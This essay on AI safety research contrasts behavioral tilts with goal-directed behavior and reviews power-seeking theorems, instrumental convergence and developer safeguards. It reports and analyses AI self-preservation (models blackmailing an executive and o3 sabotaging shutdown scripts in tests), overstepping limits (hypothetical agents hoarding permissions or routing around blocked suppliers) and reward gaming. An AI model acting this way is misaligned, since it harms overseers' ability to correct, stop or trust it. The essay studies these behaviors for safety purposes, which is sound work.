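# When AI behavioral tilts that serve no goal warrant the safeguards built for goals

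## What separates a tilt from a goal

Much AI safety research concerns systems that have goals, because a system with a goal can plan, and its plans may include steps that nobody asked for. A system can also have a *tilt*, which is a systematic lean in what it does across many situations. The system does not adjust this lean to bring about any particular outcome.

In a hypothetical example, two AI purchasing assistants at different companies nearly always order office supplies from a supplier called Norwood. Then each company's finance department removes Norwood from its list of approved suppliers. One assistant orders from the next supplier on the list and carries on. The other finds a reseller that stocks Norwood's goods, and when the finance department blocks the reseller too, the assistant asks a manager for an exemption. The assistants' order records looked alike before the removal,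 but the first had a tilt toward Norwood, while the second showed *goal-directed behavior*, which changes its means when something blocks them so that the same outcome still comes about.

The best-known arguments for worrying about AI concern systems like the assistant that kept finding ways back. They hold that a highly capable system could have almost any goal, and that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, above all power and survival, a thesis called instrumental convergence. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that language models, which learn from text and answer in text, do not behave like the single-minded maximizers in those arguments, though they may be dangerous for other reasons.

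Some language models favor particular suppliers. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave seven models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 17,014 programming requests covering 30 kinds of application, and recorded whose services the resulting code used. When the models wrote new code, the median Gini index was 0.80, on a scale where 0 means the code uses all providers equally and values near 1 mean a single provider gets nearly everything. For speech recognition, 98.6% of DeepSeek-V2.5's responses used Google's service. Some models also replaced services in code that users had supplied. The study began after one of the researchers asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a bug and the model replaced an open-source speech tool with a paid Google service. Special instructions reduced such replacements but did not eliminate them.

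Models from Google's competitors leaned toward Google, as Google's own did, which suggests a common source in their training data rather than a motive to promote their maker's products. The study counted the models' choices but did not test what they would do if the favored service were unavailable, so it doesn't show whether any of them would have behaved like the assistant that looked for a reseller.

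Researchers who measure such leanings call them *propensities*. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. It includes test questions for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to the need for power. The term "propensity" covers both tilts and goals. A score for the need for power places a system on a scale from −3 to +3, but doesn't show whether the system would try another route if someone blocked its usual one. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which introduced the measurement model behind those questions, attributes the risk to certain propensities combined with enough capability to act on them. For example, a model that communicates very well but has little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion.

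### The obstacle test

Blocking a route showed the difference between the two purchasing assistants. Nineteenth-century physiologists tried the same thing on frogs. When they put acid on the right knee of a decapitated frog, it wiped the acid off with its right foot. When they then amputated that foot, the frog would often wipe with the left one instead. Some physiologists concluded that the spinal cord must have intelligence. To pass the obstacle test, though, the frog only had to reach the same outcome by different means, whether or not its spinal cord was intelligent.

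*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalizes a similar idea by defining an agent as a system that would follow a different policy (the rule by which it picks actions) if its actions had different effects. A rock of the right size can block a pipe as well as a plug can, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their worked example is a mouse on a strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. A mouse that chooses right therefore gets the cheese with probability

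pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and a mouse that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30. Now let the ice get worse, so that p falls to 0.25 and the mouse usually slides the wrong way. A mouse that goes right out of habit finds cheese only 30% of the time. A mouse that is after the cheese, and has had enough trials to learn about the ice, switches to left and is back at 70%. As long as p stayed at 0.75, nobody watching could have told these two mice apart.

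The proviso about learning matters because a system that has a goal may still fail the test if it doesn't notice the obstacle or can't work out a way round it. Failure is therefore weaker evidence that a system lacks a goal when the system is less capable. A capable system might also hold back on purpose. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this worry about behavioral tests in general, which is why its method also searches a model's internal activity for information about goals.

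Passing also comes in degrees. A thermostat can make up for an open window by running the heater longer, but if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will switch it on when the room is cold and make the room colder. Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat as an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) excludes it on similar grounds, but credits robotic grippers with agency when they compensate for a part that responds poorly to commands. So the claim that a system has a goal is rather incomplete unless it specifies which obstacles the system can get around.

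### Why description cannot settle the matter

One influential argument comes close to implying that an observer could infer a goal from a long enough record of behavior, despite these obstacles. Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Anyone could keep swapping fruits with this trader and collect a penny each time, forever. An agent that avoids such losses has to be consistent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Highly capable AI systems would presumably avoid obvious losses, so they would look like utility maximizers, and a utility maximizer sounds like something with a goal.

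In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that the last step fails. Take any system whatever, and suppose you know what it would do after every possible history h of observations and actions. Now define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose a utility function U assigns 1 to whatever a system does at each step and less to any other behavior. The system then maximizes U, and a robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function defined the same way for its twitching. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces the argument to two premises: all behavior maximizes some utility function, and some behavior is not goal-directed. It follows that maximizing a utility function does not make a system goal-directed.

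The recipe works for both purchasing assistants. The one that moved down the list maximizes a function that gives a point for ordering from Norwood while Norwood is approved, and a point for ordering from the next supplier afterwards. But an observer can write this function down only by already knowing what the assistant would do in each case, so the function just restates the behavior and can't be used to predict it.

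Shah's critics mostly accept the mathematics and dispute how much follows from it. The *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important link between consistency and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, takes "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely, and argues that considerations of consistency push systems that way. Others argue that a training process that grades systems by later outcomes will weed out those that run in circles. This may well be right, and Shah himself thinks that people are likely to build goal-directed systems. But this is a claim about how people build AI, and it needs evidence beyond consistency alone.

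Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) raises the same difficulty. It describes a way of predicting behavior called the intentional stance. You treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. This works for people, most animals and chess computers. It also correctly predicts that a lectern will stay put, if you suppose that the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there.

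Dennett disqualifies the lectern because attributing a desire to it doesn't help us predict what it will do. We already knew it would stay put, and we chose the desire to match. The same test distinguishes the two purchasing assistants. For the assistant that moved down the list, "it wants to buy from Norwood" adds nothing to "it orders from Norwood" and leads to the wrong prediction after the rule change. For the other assistant, the same words let an observer expect it to use the reseller, or at least try some workaround.

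Shah gives an example where the two kinds of explanation fit equally well until the rules change. Two programs play tic-tac-toe identically. One searches ahead through possible moves, and the other looks up each position in a table of best replies. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, while the other keeps making the old moves and loses to almost anyone.

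### How training produces tendencies

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers. In *pretraining*, the model assigns probabilities to what comes next at each point in an enormous quantity of text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual continuation more probable. The model thus learns to broadly imitate the people who wrote the text, including their habits.

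*Supervised fine-tuning* continues in the same way with far fewer examples, each pairing a request with the kind of answer the developer wants.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program grades them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more probable. A program can do the grading where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics. An AI Frontiers essay describes how developers turned language models into "reasoning models" by rewarding long chains of reasoning that reach correct answers. According to the essay, this kind of training is expected to pull models away from human-like behavior because it rewards whatever works.

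Developers use *preference training* for requests that have no checkable answer. People, or AI models standing in for them, choose the better of two responses, and the developer trains the model to produce responses like the chosen ones. Often a separate model learns to predict these choices and supplies the scores for reinforcement learning.

Any of these stages can produce a tilt, and they complicate the obstacle test. Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because only the process adapts when the effects of actions change. They treat the thermostat the same way. It would not adapt to a heater that cools, but designers who knew about such a heater would have built a different thermostat. A language model is a harder case because its parameters stay fixed during use, but it reads error messages and can change course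 within a task. Evaluators can therefore test the model itself with obstacles.

Even when a model has only a tilt, its training may act like a goal by replacing a removed behavior with another that earns the same reward. Suppose human raters like flattery, and a model has picked up a habit of complimenting users. If the developers remove the compliments, the model does not look for a substitute, because it has only a tilt. But the next round of preference training may well produce one, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes, because the raters reward that too. An engineer who tested only the finished model would see a harmless habit and miss the training pressure that keeps producing similar ones.

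### Drives, with and without limits

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt proposed the term *drive* for a coherent pattern of behavior that pushes a system or its surroundings toward some outcome. He preferred the word to "goal" because behavior can have large effects without being goal-directed, as with a bull in a china shop. A model shows a drive if it insists on a fact it made up and tries to persuade a user who doubts it, whereas making up the fact is bad behavior but not yet a drive.

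Steinhardt's cases include Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which in early 2023 tried to persuade a user that the year was 2022 and turned manipulative when the user disagreed. He guessed that a useful habit of countering misinformation had combined with examples of manipulation from the pretraining text. He compares such drives to hunting in house cats, which acquired the behavior to survive but hunt birds even when they are well fed.

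Sydney would have done fairly well on an obstacle test, at least within that one conversation, because it tried new tactics when it met disagreement. Some drives are therefore tilts, while others are goal-directed over a short period, and one has to block a drive to find out which kind it is.

Steinhardt also distinguishes drives that limit themselves, such as thirst, which ends when you drink, from drives such as fear and ambition, which can continue without any natural stopping point. He expects most drives in AI systems to be self-limiting, because a drive without limits would interfere with everything else a model has to do in varied training and would lower its scores. He says exceptions may arise when a drive is so consistently useful that training never limits it, when further training on a narrow task removes a limit that earlier training had created, or when a drive is active too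 rarely to have lowered the model's scores. Steinhardt ran no experiment to check this reasoning, but the distinction also applies to tilts. A habit of adding warnings to medical answers may stop at one warning per answer, or it may continue until the answer is mostly warnings.

### Stable, broad and self-reinforcing

A tilt is *stable* if it persists over time and through further training, *broad* if it appears in unrelated contexts, and *self-reinforcing* if its effects make the same behavior more common later. Each property can occur without the others, but they are easy to confuse because the most worrying tilts would have all three.

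Suppose a model mistranslates one Portuguese idiom and keeps doing so through several rounds of retraining because nobody corrects it. This tilt is stable, but it is narrow because it affects only that idiom, and one mistranslation doesn't make another more likely.

A developer who gives a model a standing instruction to be cautious gets a tilt that is broad but not stable. Romero and colleagues describe how researchers shift a model along a scale such as risk aversion by changing the instructions that precede its tasks. The caution may appear in both financial advice and computer security, but it disappears when someone deletes the instruction.

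A chatbot that gets stuck on a phrase is an example of self-reinforcement alone. The model continues the text in front of it, so each repetition in the conversation makes another more likely. But the loop involves only a single phrase and ends when the user opens a new conversation.

There is good evidence that the supplier habit is broad within programming. Zhang and colleagues found strong preferences across many kinds of application, with Google or Amazon coming out on top in most of them. They did not test whether the same models would recommend Google in a conversation about holiday planning. The study provides little evidence about stability, since it examined each model once and did not follow any through later training. The researchers warn of digital monopolies, and the habit could plausibly reinforce itself if generated code ends up in public collections and later models learn from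 it, but they did not measure this effect.

Breadth is especially easy to overestimate. For this reason, Romero and colleagues wrote their questions for each propensity in ten different contexts. They also warn that the personalities researchers induce in language models may not stay consistent across questionnaires or languages, at least in models that predate reasoning models.

### The measures that developers apply to suspected goals

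Developers who suspect that a system has a dangerous goal can use a fairly settled set of measures, here called the *safety treatment*. Each measure addresses a feature that makes goals dangerous.

| Measure | What it involves | Feature of goals it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modeling | Writing out, step by step, how a system could cause harm | Planning |
| Tests before release | Staging situations in which a harmful plan would pay off | Planning, pursuit of power |
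| Audits | Having independent people examine the system's behavior, training and internal workings | Concealment |
| Monitoring | Checking what the system does in actual use | Concealment, plans spread over many steps |
| Withholding release | Keeping the system away from users and outside tools | Pursuit of power |
| Rollback | Replacing the system with an earlier version | Resistance to correction |

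The safeguards in the table respond to different risks. A system that plans can reach a harmful outcome by a route nobody has seen it take, so developers have to think through the possible routes in advance. A system that conceals its aims may pass every test it recognizes as a test, so developers bring in independent auditors and keep monitoring it after release. If a system would resist correction, its operators need a way to replace it without its cooperation. A system that seeks power becomes harder to stop with each account or tool it gains, which is a reason to keep it in the laboratory until the doubts about it are resolved.

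Much of this now appears in policy. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, for companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models. Signatories commit to running light tests at set points during development, doing a full risk assessment before release, and then monitoring the model and recording serious incidents. If they judge the risk unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the model again.

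None of these commitments requires proof that a model has a goal. According to the law firm BCLP, an appendix to the chapter lists propensities as well as capabilities as sources of large-scale risk. Its examples include discriminatory bias and unreliable performance, which don't require a plan, along with misalignment with human intent and lawlessness, which could involve one.

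## The argument that goals lead to power, and what remains without goals

Several of these safeguards exist because researchers expect a capable system with a goal to seek power. The expectation goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) opens with a chess-playing robot. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess can't win once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a system similar reasons to improve itself, to keep its goal from changing and to acquire resources. He described these drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (quoted in Clark, *The Veto Variable*, 2026).

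In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave instrumental convergence its standard form. He argued that some means are useful for a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers often group these as power, because each makes an agent better able to achieve its goals, whatever they are.

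Another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, built a full argument for catastrophic risk on this thesis in a 2021 report. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out as six premises about the years up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
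4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. This loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on those before it, so the probabilities multiply. Someone who gave every premise an 80% chance would put the conclusion at about 26%.

Instrumental convergence supports the premise about seeking power, because power would help with so many goals. It also supports the premise about alignment, because it is hard to think of a useful goal that power would not help with. The argument doesn't apply to a tilt, because a tilt serves no goal that power could help achieve. Tilts could still be unsafe, but for reasons other than instrumental convergence.

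### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) replaced examples like the chess robot with a proof. The proof uses *Markov decision processes*, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and a reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward over time.

Suppose an agent has two possible first moves. One leads to shutdown, where it remains forever. The other leads to a hub, from which it can go on to any of three end states, a, b or c, and stay there. The agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited time, so only the state where it ends up matters. Now draw the rewards for shutdown, a, b and c independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four is equally likely to get the highest reward, so

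P(max(r_a, r_b, r_c) > r_shutdown) = 3/4.

Three quarters of reward functions therefore favor the hub, though none of them gives survival any special value.

The power of a state is roughly the reward an optimal agent could expect from that state onward, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the hub has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. An action is power-seeking if it leads to states with more power.

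The proof does not need independent draws. The values of a reward function, say 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The 10 falls on shutdown in 6 of them and on a, b or c in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with this kind of symmetry, at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function favor the side with more options. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later proved that the share is at least three quarters for choices like this one.

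The original proof assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely and a policy that is exactly optimal. It also gives every rearrangement equal weight, although people write reward functions to get something in particular. The result depends on the agent's patience too. An agent that cared only about the next step would compare the reward for shutdown with the reward for the hub itself, and would prefer each in half of the rearrangements. Turner and colleagues caution that real tasks are often only partly observable, that trained policies are rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

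Seeking power is also not always the best policy in their framework. In one of their environments, one move leads to a position from which the agent can reach three end states, while another leads more directly to two of the same three. With uniformly distributed rewards, the position with three end states has more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But moving there is optimal for only a third of reward functions, those that give the highest reward to the end state the direct route misses. For the other two thirds, the direct route reaches the best end state sooner.

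### What retargetability adds

Turner and Tadepalli also dropped the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces an outcome. In the example, let S contain only shutdown and H contain a, b and c. The procedure is *retargetable* from S to H if, for every setting that leads to S, some rearrangement of that setting leads to H.

Suppose each setting that leads to S has n such rearrangements, and no two of these settings share any. Every S-setting then has n H-settings of its own, so H-settings outnumber S-settings by at least n to 1. In the example, n is 3 because shutdown's reward can be swapped with that of a, b or c, and H-settings again make up three quarters of the total.

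Very different procedures meet this condition. An agent that always picks the end state with the *lowest* reward also avoids shutdown for three quarters of reward functions. An agent that ignores rewards and picks an end state at random avoids shutdown three times out of four. None of this requires a desire for power, because there are more ways to end up outside shutdown than in it.

But it matters whether the agent chooses among outcomes or among moves. An agent that picked its first move at random would enter shutdown half the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare the difference to that between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. They discuss the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, whose character has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose the character dies unless it climbs down a ladder. If the settings attach values directly to actions,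 four fifths of the rearrangements favor a fatal action. If the settings attach values to where the character ends up, most favor climbing down and surviving.

A tilt is more like a preference over actions than a preference over outcomes. The counting argument does not imply that preferences over actions generally favor survival or power. For this reason, Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability over actions less concerning, though also less useful in practice.

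A system that always does the same thing is not retargetable. The paper's example, labeled "stubborn", picks the same action whatever the setting. A fixed tilt works the same way. Language models are highly retargetable in most respects, since a user can switch one from translating a letter to debugging a program by changing a sentence. A tilt is whatever stays the same through such changes. If a model asks for administrator rights whether it is translating or debugging, we can't predict the habit or rule it out by counting the model's possible instructions.

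But Turner and Tadepalli attribute retargetability to the training process, and power-seeking to the policy it produces. A company might train an agent for technical support that can finish a job by giving back all the access it received, or by keeping its access to the mail server, the code repository or the billing system. The company scores each of these four endings, and training turns the one with the highest score into a habit. The finished agent has a tilt, in that it only repeats this habit and doesn't look for another way in if someone revokes its password. The training process, however, is retargetable, because giving the top score to a different ending produces a different habit, and three of the four endings leave the agent with some access.

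This agent seeks power by the theorem's definition, because its actions lead to states with more options. The definition depends only on where a policy leads, not on whether the policy would reach those states by another route if someone blocked the usual one. A system can therefore count as power-seeking under the theorems and still fail the obstacle test.

Such a habit can arise only if training can produce it. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never obtains the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, so rewarding it for items in other rooms cannot teach it to leave the first room. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much better, and Turner and Tadepalli expect improved algorithms to be more retargetable in general.

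The share of scorings that lead to a habit is also not the habit's probability. The support company would presumably score returning access highest. But if it scored only speed, and returning access took a minute, training would favor keeping access. The cause would then be an omission in the scoring rather than the number of alternatives.

### From useful to catastrophic

Even where the theorems apply, Carlsmith's conclusion is a long way off. Thorstad divides the distance into three claims:

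- *Goal Realization*: certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom asserts Goal Realization in his definition and infers Goal Pursuit from it. Thorstad objects that agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is even larger. Most people pursue some money and influence, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to control all of humanity.

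Defenders of the argument often reply that AI systems will be misaligned and so will lack such scruples. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but points out that even a system valuing green tea slightly too much would be misaligned. The argument works only if AI systems give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else enough to outweigh it. The known cases are much milder. One agent, rewarded for leaving no visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. Another learned to collect keys instead of opening chests with them.

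Thorstad adds that these were simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up research if its only goal were to cure cancer quickly, and it said no on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, because a model with tools and a task may not do what it said it would.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews tests that come closer. Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies access to a simulated company's email, where they could discover that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Several models threatened to expose the affair. In tests by the research organization Palisade, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with an explicit one.

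The researchers designed these situations to provoke misconduct, in Anthropic's case by removing less harmful options. Chin also reports that recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original blackmail test. The experiments make Goal Pursuit more credible than a conversation with GPT-4o would suggest, but threatening one executive is very far from Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

One of Thorstad's three objections to filling the gap with the theorem of Turner and colleagues is that the theorem doesn't show that a system would seek to disempower people. It concerns resistance to shutdown, which would make a system that already sought to disempower people harder to stop. Power in the theorem also means being well placed to achieve one's own goals, so an agent might seek it in order to save the whales.

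He also proposes a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces shutdown with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states in which the agent could settle, and the hub still leads to three, then 10 out of 13 reward functions favor Dreamland by the same counting as before. If that counting is valid, developers can make AI systems safe by giving them a Dreamland to enter. Objecting that a sensible agent would treat all ten states as much the same means giving up the counting, and with it the reason for expecting the agent to avoid shutdown.

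Thorstad's remaining objection is that rearranging rewards tells us little about any actual agent. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those values swapped would prefer to rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more rearrangements that favor crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, whether a trained system avoids shutdown depends on its training, which the theorem does not model.

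These objections are good reasons not to read the theorem as a forecast. They are weaker when training is crude and developers can't tell which of many possible behaviors it has produced, because the number of possible behaviors of each kind is then at least some guide to which kind is likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

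### Biases and a limited core

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines what one could predict about an agent with randomly selected desires. Clark reports that Gallow finds such an agent somewhat inclined, though not guaranteed, to make choices that preserve its desires or leave it more choices later. But Gallow would not give better than even odds that it will make choices that promote its own survival, a weaker prediction than the hub example suggests. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people might not preserve an agent's options, since it could leave fewer other agents to interact with.

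In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited core of the thesis with fewer assumptions about the environment than the earlier theorems make. His agent maximizes expected utility in a tree of choices and chance events with a finite number of outcomes. Its utility function is random. Each outcome is as likely as any other to have a given utility, and only functions that value all outcomes equally are excluded.

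Tarsney measures an agent's power at a given point by the set of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it could bring about from there. If one branch of the tree offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose the branch with more. If that branch extends the other in every direction, so that the agent could do a little better whatever its goal, the agent will choose it with probability 1. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and so bring about what would have happened without it.

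Gallow has warned that such results can become trivial, because defining power as an ability to pursue one's ends without any drawback already makes it useful. Tarsney replies that his own results also imply that an agent will accept some small chance of a bad outcome to get more power, if having more would be strictly better for it.

Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, with each branch offering something that the other lacks. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such branches and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. On one branch, the agent can eliminate any single outcome, and the other three then have a chance of 1/3 each. On the other branch, it can raise the chance of any single outcome to 1/2, and the other three then have a chance of 1/6 each. The expected utilities depend on what the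 agent likes:

| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Raise the chance of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent prefers the power to prevent the worst outcomes if it is easy to please, and the power to promote the best outcomes if it is hard to please. Nobody can say which branch a random agent will probably take without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

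The thesis predicts most when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because such power would serve almost any goal. Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict rather little in a world where many agents hold one another in check. One agent's power also doesn't always come at the expense of others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings.

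### What a tilt lacks

Tarsney excludes utility functions that value all outcomes equally, which rules out systems with no final goals. In his view, such systems hardly count as agents. His results therefore don't cover a system that has only tilts, which may end up with power but has no goal for that power to serve.

A system without a goal also has no reason to resist correction. Clark argues that a system with a goal is worse off whenever people might revoke that goal, because a goal that takes time is less likely to be achieved if someone may cancel it halfway. This gives the system a reason to make human intervention less likely, if it regards the goal as settled and sees no benefit in correction. A system that is unsure of its goal may do better by deferring to people.

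By contrast, when developers remove the first purchasing assistant's habit of ordering from Norwood, they don't prevent it from achieving anything it was trying to achieve. The habit gives it no reason to behave differently during tests or to copy itself elsewhere before retraining. A tilt can still be hard to correct, because developers may fail to notice it or the next round of training may produce it again.

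A tilt also doesn't lead a system to search for new ways to reach an outcome. If a safeguard blocks the usual behavior, the system may repeat the behavior and be blocked each time, or show it wherever the safeguard is absent, but the tilt doesn't lead it to study the safeguard and find a way past it. Past failures therefore predict future ones better than they would for a system with a goal. But one system can have both tilts and goals. A model with a tilt may still plan skillfully for the tasks users give it, and its tilt can affect those plans.

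### Acquiring access with no further aim

A tilt can still produce some of the behavior that instrumental convergence predicts. Suppose developers train a coding agent to finish tasks, and it fails more often when it lacks a permission. Asking for broad permissions at the start then raises its scores, and training may turn this into a habit that appears even on tasks that need no permissions. The agent carries on without the permissions if an administrator refuses, but it keeps any it is granted and never uses most of them. If it does 40 jobs a week and keeps one unneeded permission from every fourth job, it will have 520 unneeded permissions after a year.

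These permissions are dangerous mainly because they make other failures more damaging. An attacker who takes over the agent gets all 520. A user with bad intentions can give the agent a task that exploits them, and the agent can mistakenly delete a database it should never have been able to reach. The habit also has no natural stopping point, like the drives without limits Steinhardt describes.

Palisade has suggested how training might produce something similar. According to Chin, its researchers point out that training on mathematics and coding mainly rewards the correct final answer, so it may also reward working around obstacles, including instructions. The sabotage of the shutdown script could then come from a habit of clearing obstacles rather than a plan to survive.

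A habit of overriding restrictions is hard to classify as a tilt or a goal. A model with this habit tries another method when something blocks it, but only to complete its current task. It is goal-directed within each task, but across tasks it has only a tilt toward overriding restrictions, because the overrides serve no shared outcome beyond the tasks themselves.

Palisade's results only partly fit this explanation. Models resisted shutdown more when the researchers told them they would never run again. This information should not affect a system that only removes obstacles to its current task. It could affect a model that aims to survive, but also one that imitates how characters in its training text react to such news.

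A further experiment could help separate these explanations by letting a model finish all its problems before the shutdown and preventing it from editing the shutdown script. A model that only clears obstacles from its task would have no reason to interfere, while a model that aimed at its own survival would look for another way to stop the script. A model that imitates threatened characters might make one dramatic attempt and then give up.

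### Whether the objections narrow the gap

If the critics are right, the fact that a system has a goal predicts less than many researchers have assumed. The danger depends on what the goal is, what else the system values, how developers trained it and how much power it can get. The danger of a tilt also depends on particulars, such as what the behavior is and what access the system has. To that extent, the objections reduce the difference between goals and tilts.

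These objections narrow the gap between goals and tilts only by making goals less alarming. Someone who accepted every objection could conclude that developers should relax their safeguards against goals rather than extend them to tilts. Part of the gap also survives the objections. Thorstad directs his criticism mainly at the steps after Goal Realization, and Tarsney defends a version of the claim that power is useful. Gallow finds that even random desires bias an agent toward preserving them. And a system with a goal can look for new ways past a safeguard, even if it would never try to disempower humanity.

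One reassurance about goals may work less well for tilts. Thorstad expects advanced systems to avoid extreme means because they understand what people value and can weigh it against their other aims. Such weighing can restrain what a system does to achieve an outcome, but a habit may operate without it. A language model might keep its unused permissions even though it can explain why an agent should return them.

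A tilt involves no planning to gain influence, so it can have a large effect only through repetition or through some process outside the system that makes the behavior more common. In the permissions example, a company that ran 1,000 copies of the coding agent would have granted 520,000 unneeded permissions after a year through repetition alone, although no copy was trying to accumulate them.

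## How training strengthens behavior that serves no goal

Training is one outside process that can make a tilt more common. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that scores well, whatever the model's reason for it. It can therefore strengthen a habit that happens to raise scores, just as it can strengthen a deliberate plan.

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed a way to predict AI behavior from this fact. Their *behavioral selection model* treats a system's decisions as the product of many *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the system that influence its actions and that training can strengthen or weaken. One of their examples is a circuit that makes a robot reach for trash whenever trash appears near the center of its view. If reaching for trash earns reward, training strengthens the circuit, even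 if it contains no representation of a clean room.

One way to measure a pattern's influence is to remove it, for instance by setting some of the model's parameters to zero, and see how far the probabilities of the model's actions move:

influence = Σ P_without(a) × ln[P_without(a) / P_with(a)].

The sum runs over all possible actions a. P_with(a) is the probability that the intact model takes action a, and P_without(a) is the probability after the pattern is removed. Suppose a coding agent asks for administrator rights on 90% of its jobs. If removing one pattern reduces this to 10%, the pattern's influence is 1.76. If removing it only reduces this to 89%, the influence is about 0.0005. Mallen and Shlegeris call a pattern highly influential if it has a large effect across many contexts, so a highly influential pattern that serves no goal would be a broad tilt.

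### Three kinds of pattern that training favors

Mallen and Shlegeris work through the case of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a *reward model*, a second model that judges quality. They draw the process as a causal graph, which in simplified form is a single chain:

actions → tests passed and quality score → reward → influence in deployment → later effects.

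"Deployment" here means any use of the system for real work, inside or outside the company that built it. Reward leads to influence because training strengthens the patterns responsible for rewarded actions. To predict whether a pattern will gain influence, you work out which actions it produces and whether training rewards them. A pattern that produces correct code gains influence, and one that also satisfies tests containing mistakes gains more. A pattern that raises the reward number in a log file gains nothing from doing so, unless the change also affects the number that training uses.

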